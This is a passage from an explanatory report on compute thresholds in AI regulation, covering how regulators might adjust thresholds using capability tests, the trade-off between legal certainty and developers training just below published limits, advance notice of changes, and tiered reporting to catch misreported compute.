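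Finally, a regulator could use test results to adjust the threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes lowering it whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than any before. Suppose a regulator chose 10²⁵ FLOP because reaching a certain score took that much compute, and a new model then reached the same score with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The threshold would fall to that figure, or to 2 × 10²⁴ with a twofold safety margin. The paper proposes using broad tests of ability for this, because tests for specific dangers can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

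Their aim is to stop dangerous training runs, which partly explains why they want a substantial margin. A reporting law that set its threshold by the most efficient developer would cover many weak models from less efficient developers, given the 41-fold spread that Mertens and colleagues found. Erben and colleagues would raise the threshold if evaluations kept showing that the models above it posed little risk.

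### Certainty and evasion

The more closely a rule follows capability, the harder it is for a developer to know in advance whether it will apply. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that evaluators may also reach different conclusions about the same model, so its legal status could depend on who tested it. Small organisations would find thorough testing hardest to afford, and might have to pay for it only to confirm that their models were exempt.

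A published number has the opposite weakness, because developers can aim just below it. Cohere describes how a company could limit its training compute and improve the model in other ways. Under Biden's order, a company could also have kept biological sequences to less than half of its training data, so that the general threshold applied instead of the much lower one for biology. Heim and Koessler reply that using less compute also makes a model less capable. That is true if developers keep the same methods, but a threshold gives them a reason to change methods, for example by relying more on distillation.

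None of this shows that developers have trained models to avoid a threshold. Low totals may reflect better methods, and Anthropic has asked for a threshold that would cover more of its own models. The incentive to avoid a threshold also depends on the consequences of crossing it. Few companies would redesign a $100 million training run to avoid filling in a form, but more might do so to avoid months of delay.

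Regulators could give developers reasonable notice without promising never to change the threshold. Training runs typically take two to six months, according to Erben and colleagues, who suggest publishing a non-binding forecast of future thresholds. Regulators that designate models by capability could give similar notice by publishing the criteria and giving developers time to comply. The American government did neither when it restricted individual models in June 2026.

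Erben and colleagues also propose investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, mainly to catch false reports. This could also identify efficient models from honest developers that deserve testing. A regulator would need compute totals for models below the testing threshold to include them, so it would have to set a lower threshold for reporting. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a 2024 American proposal with tiers of this kind. Developers of smaller models would register them and run benchmarks, while developers of larger ones would need an approved safety plan before training. A company could still keep its model just under the upper threshold, but the regulator would see its benchmark scores and could decide to test it anyway.
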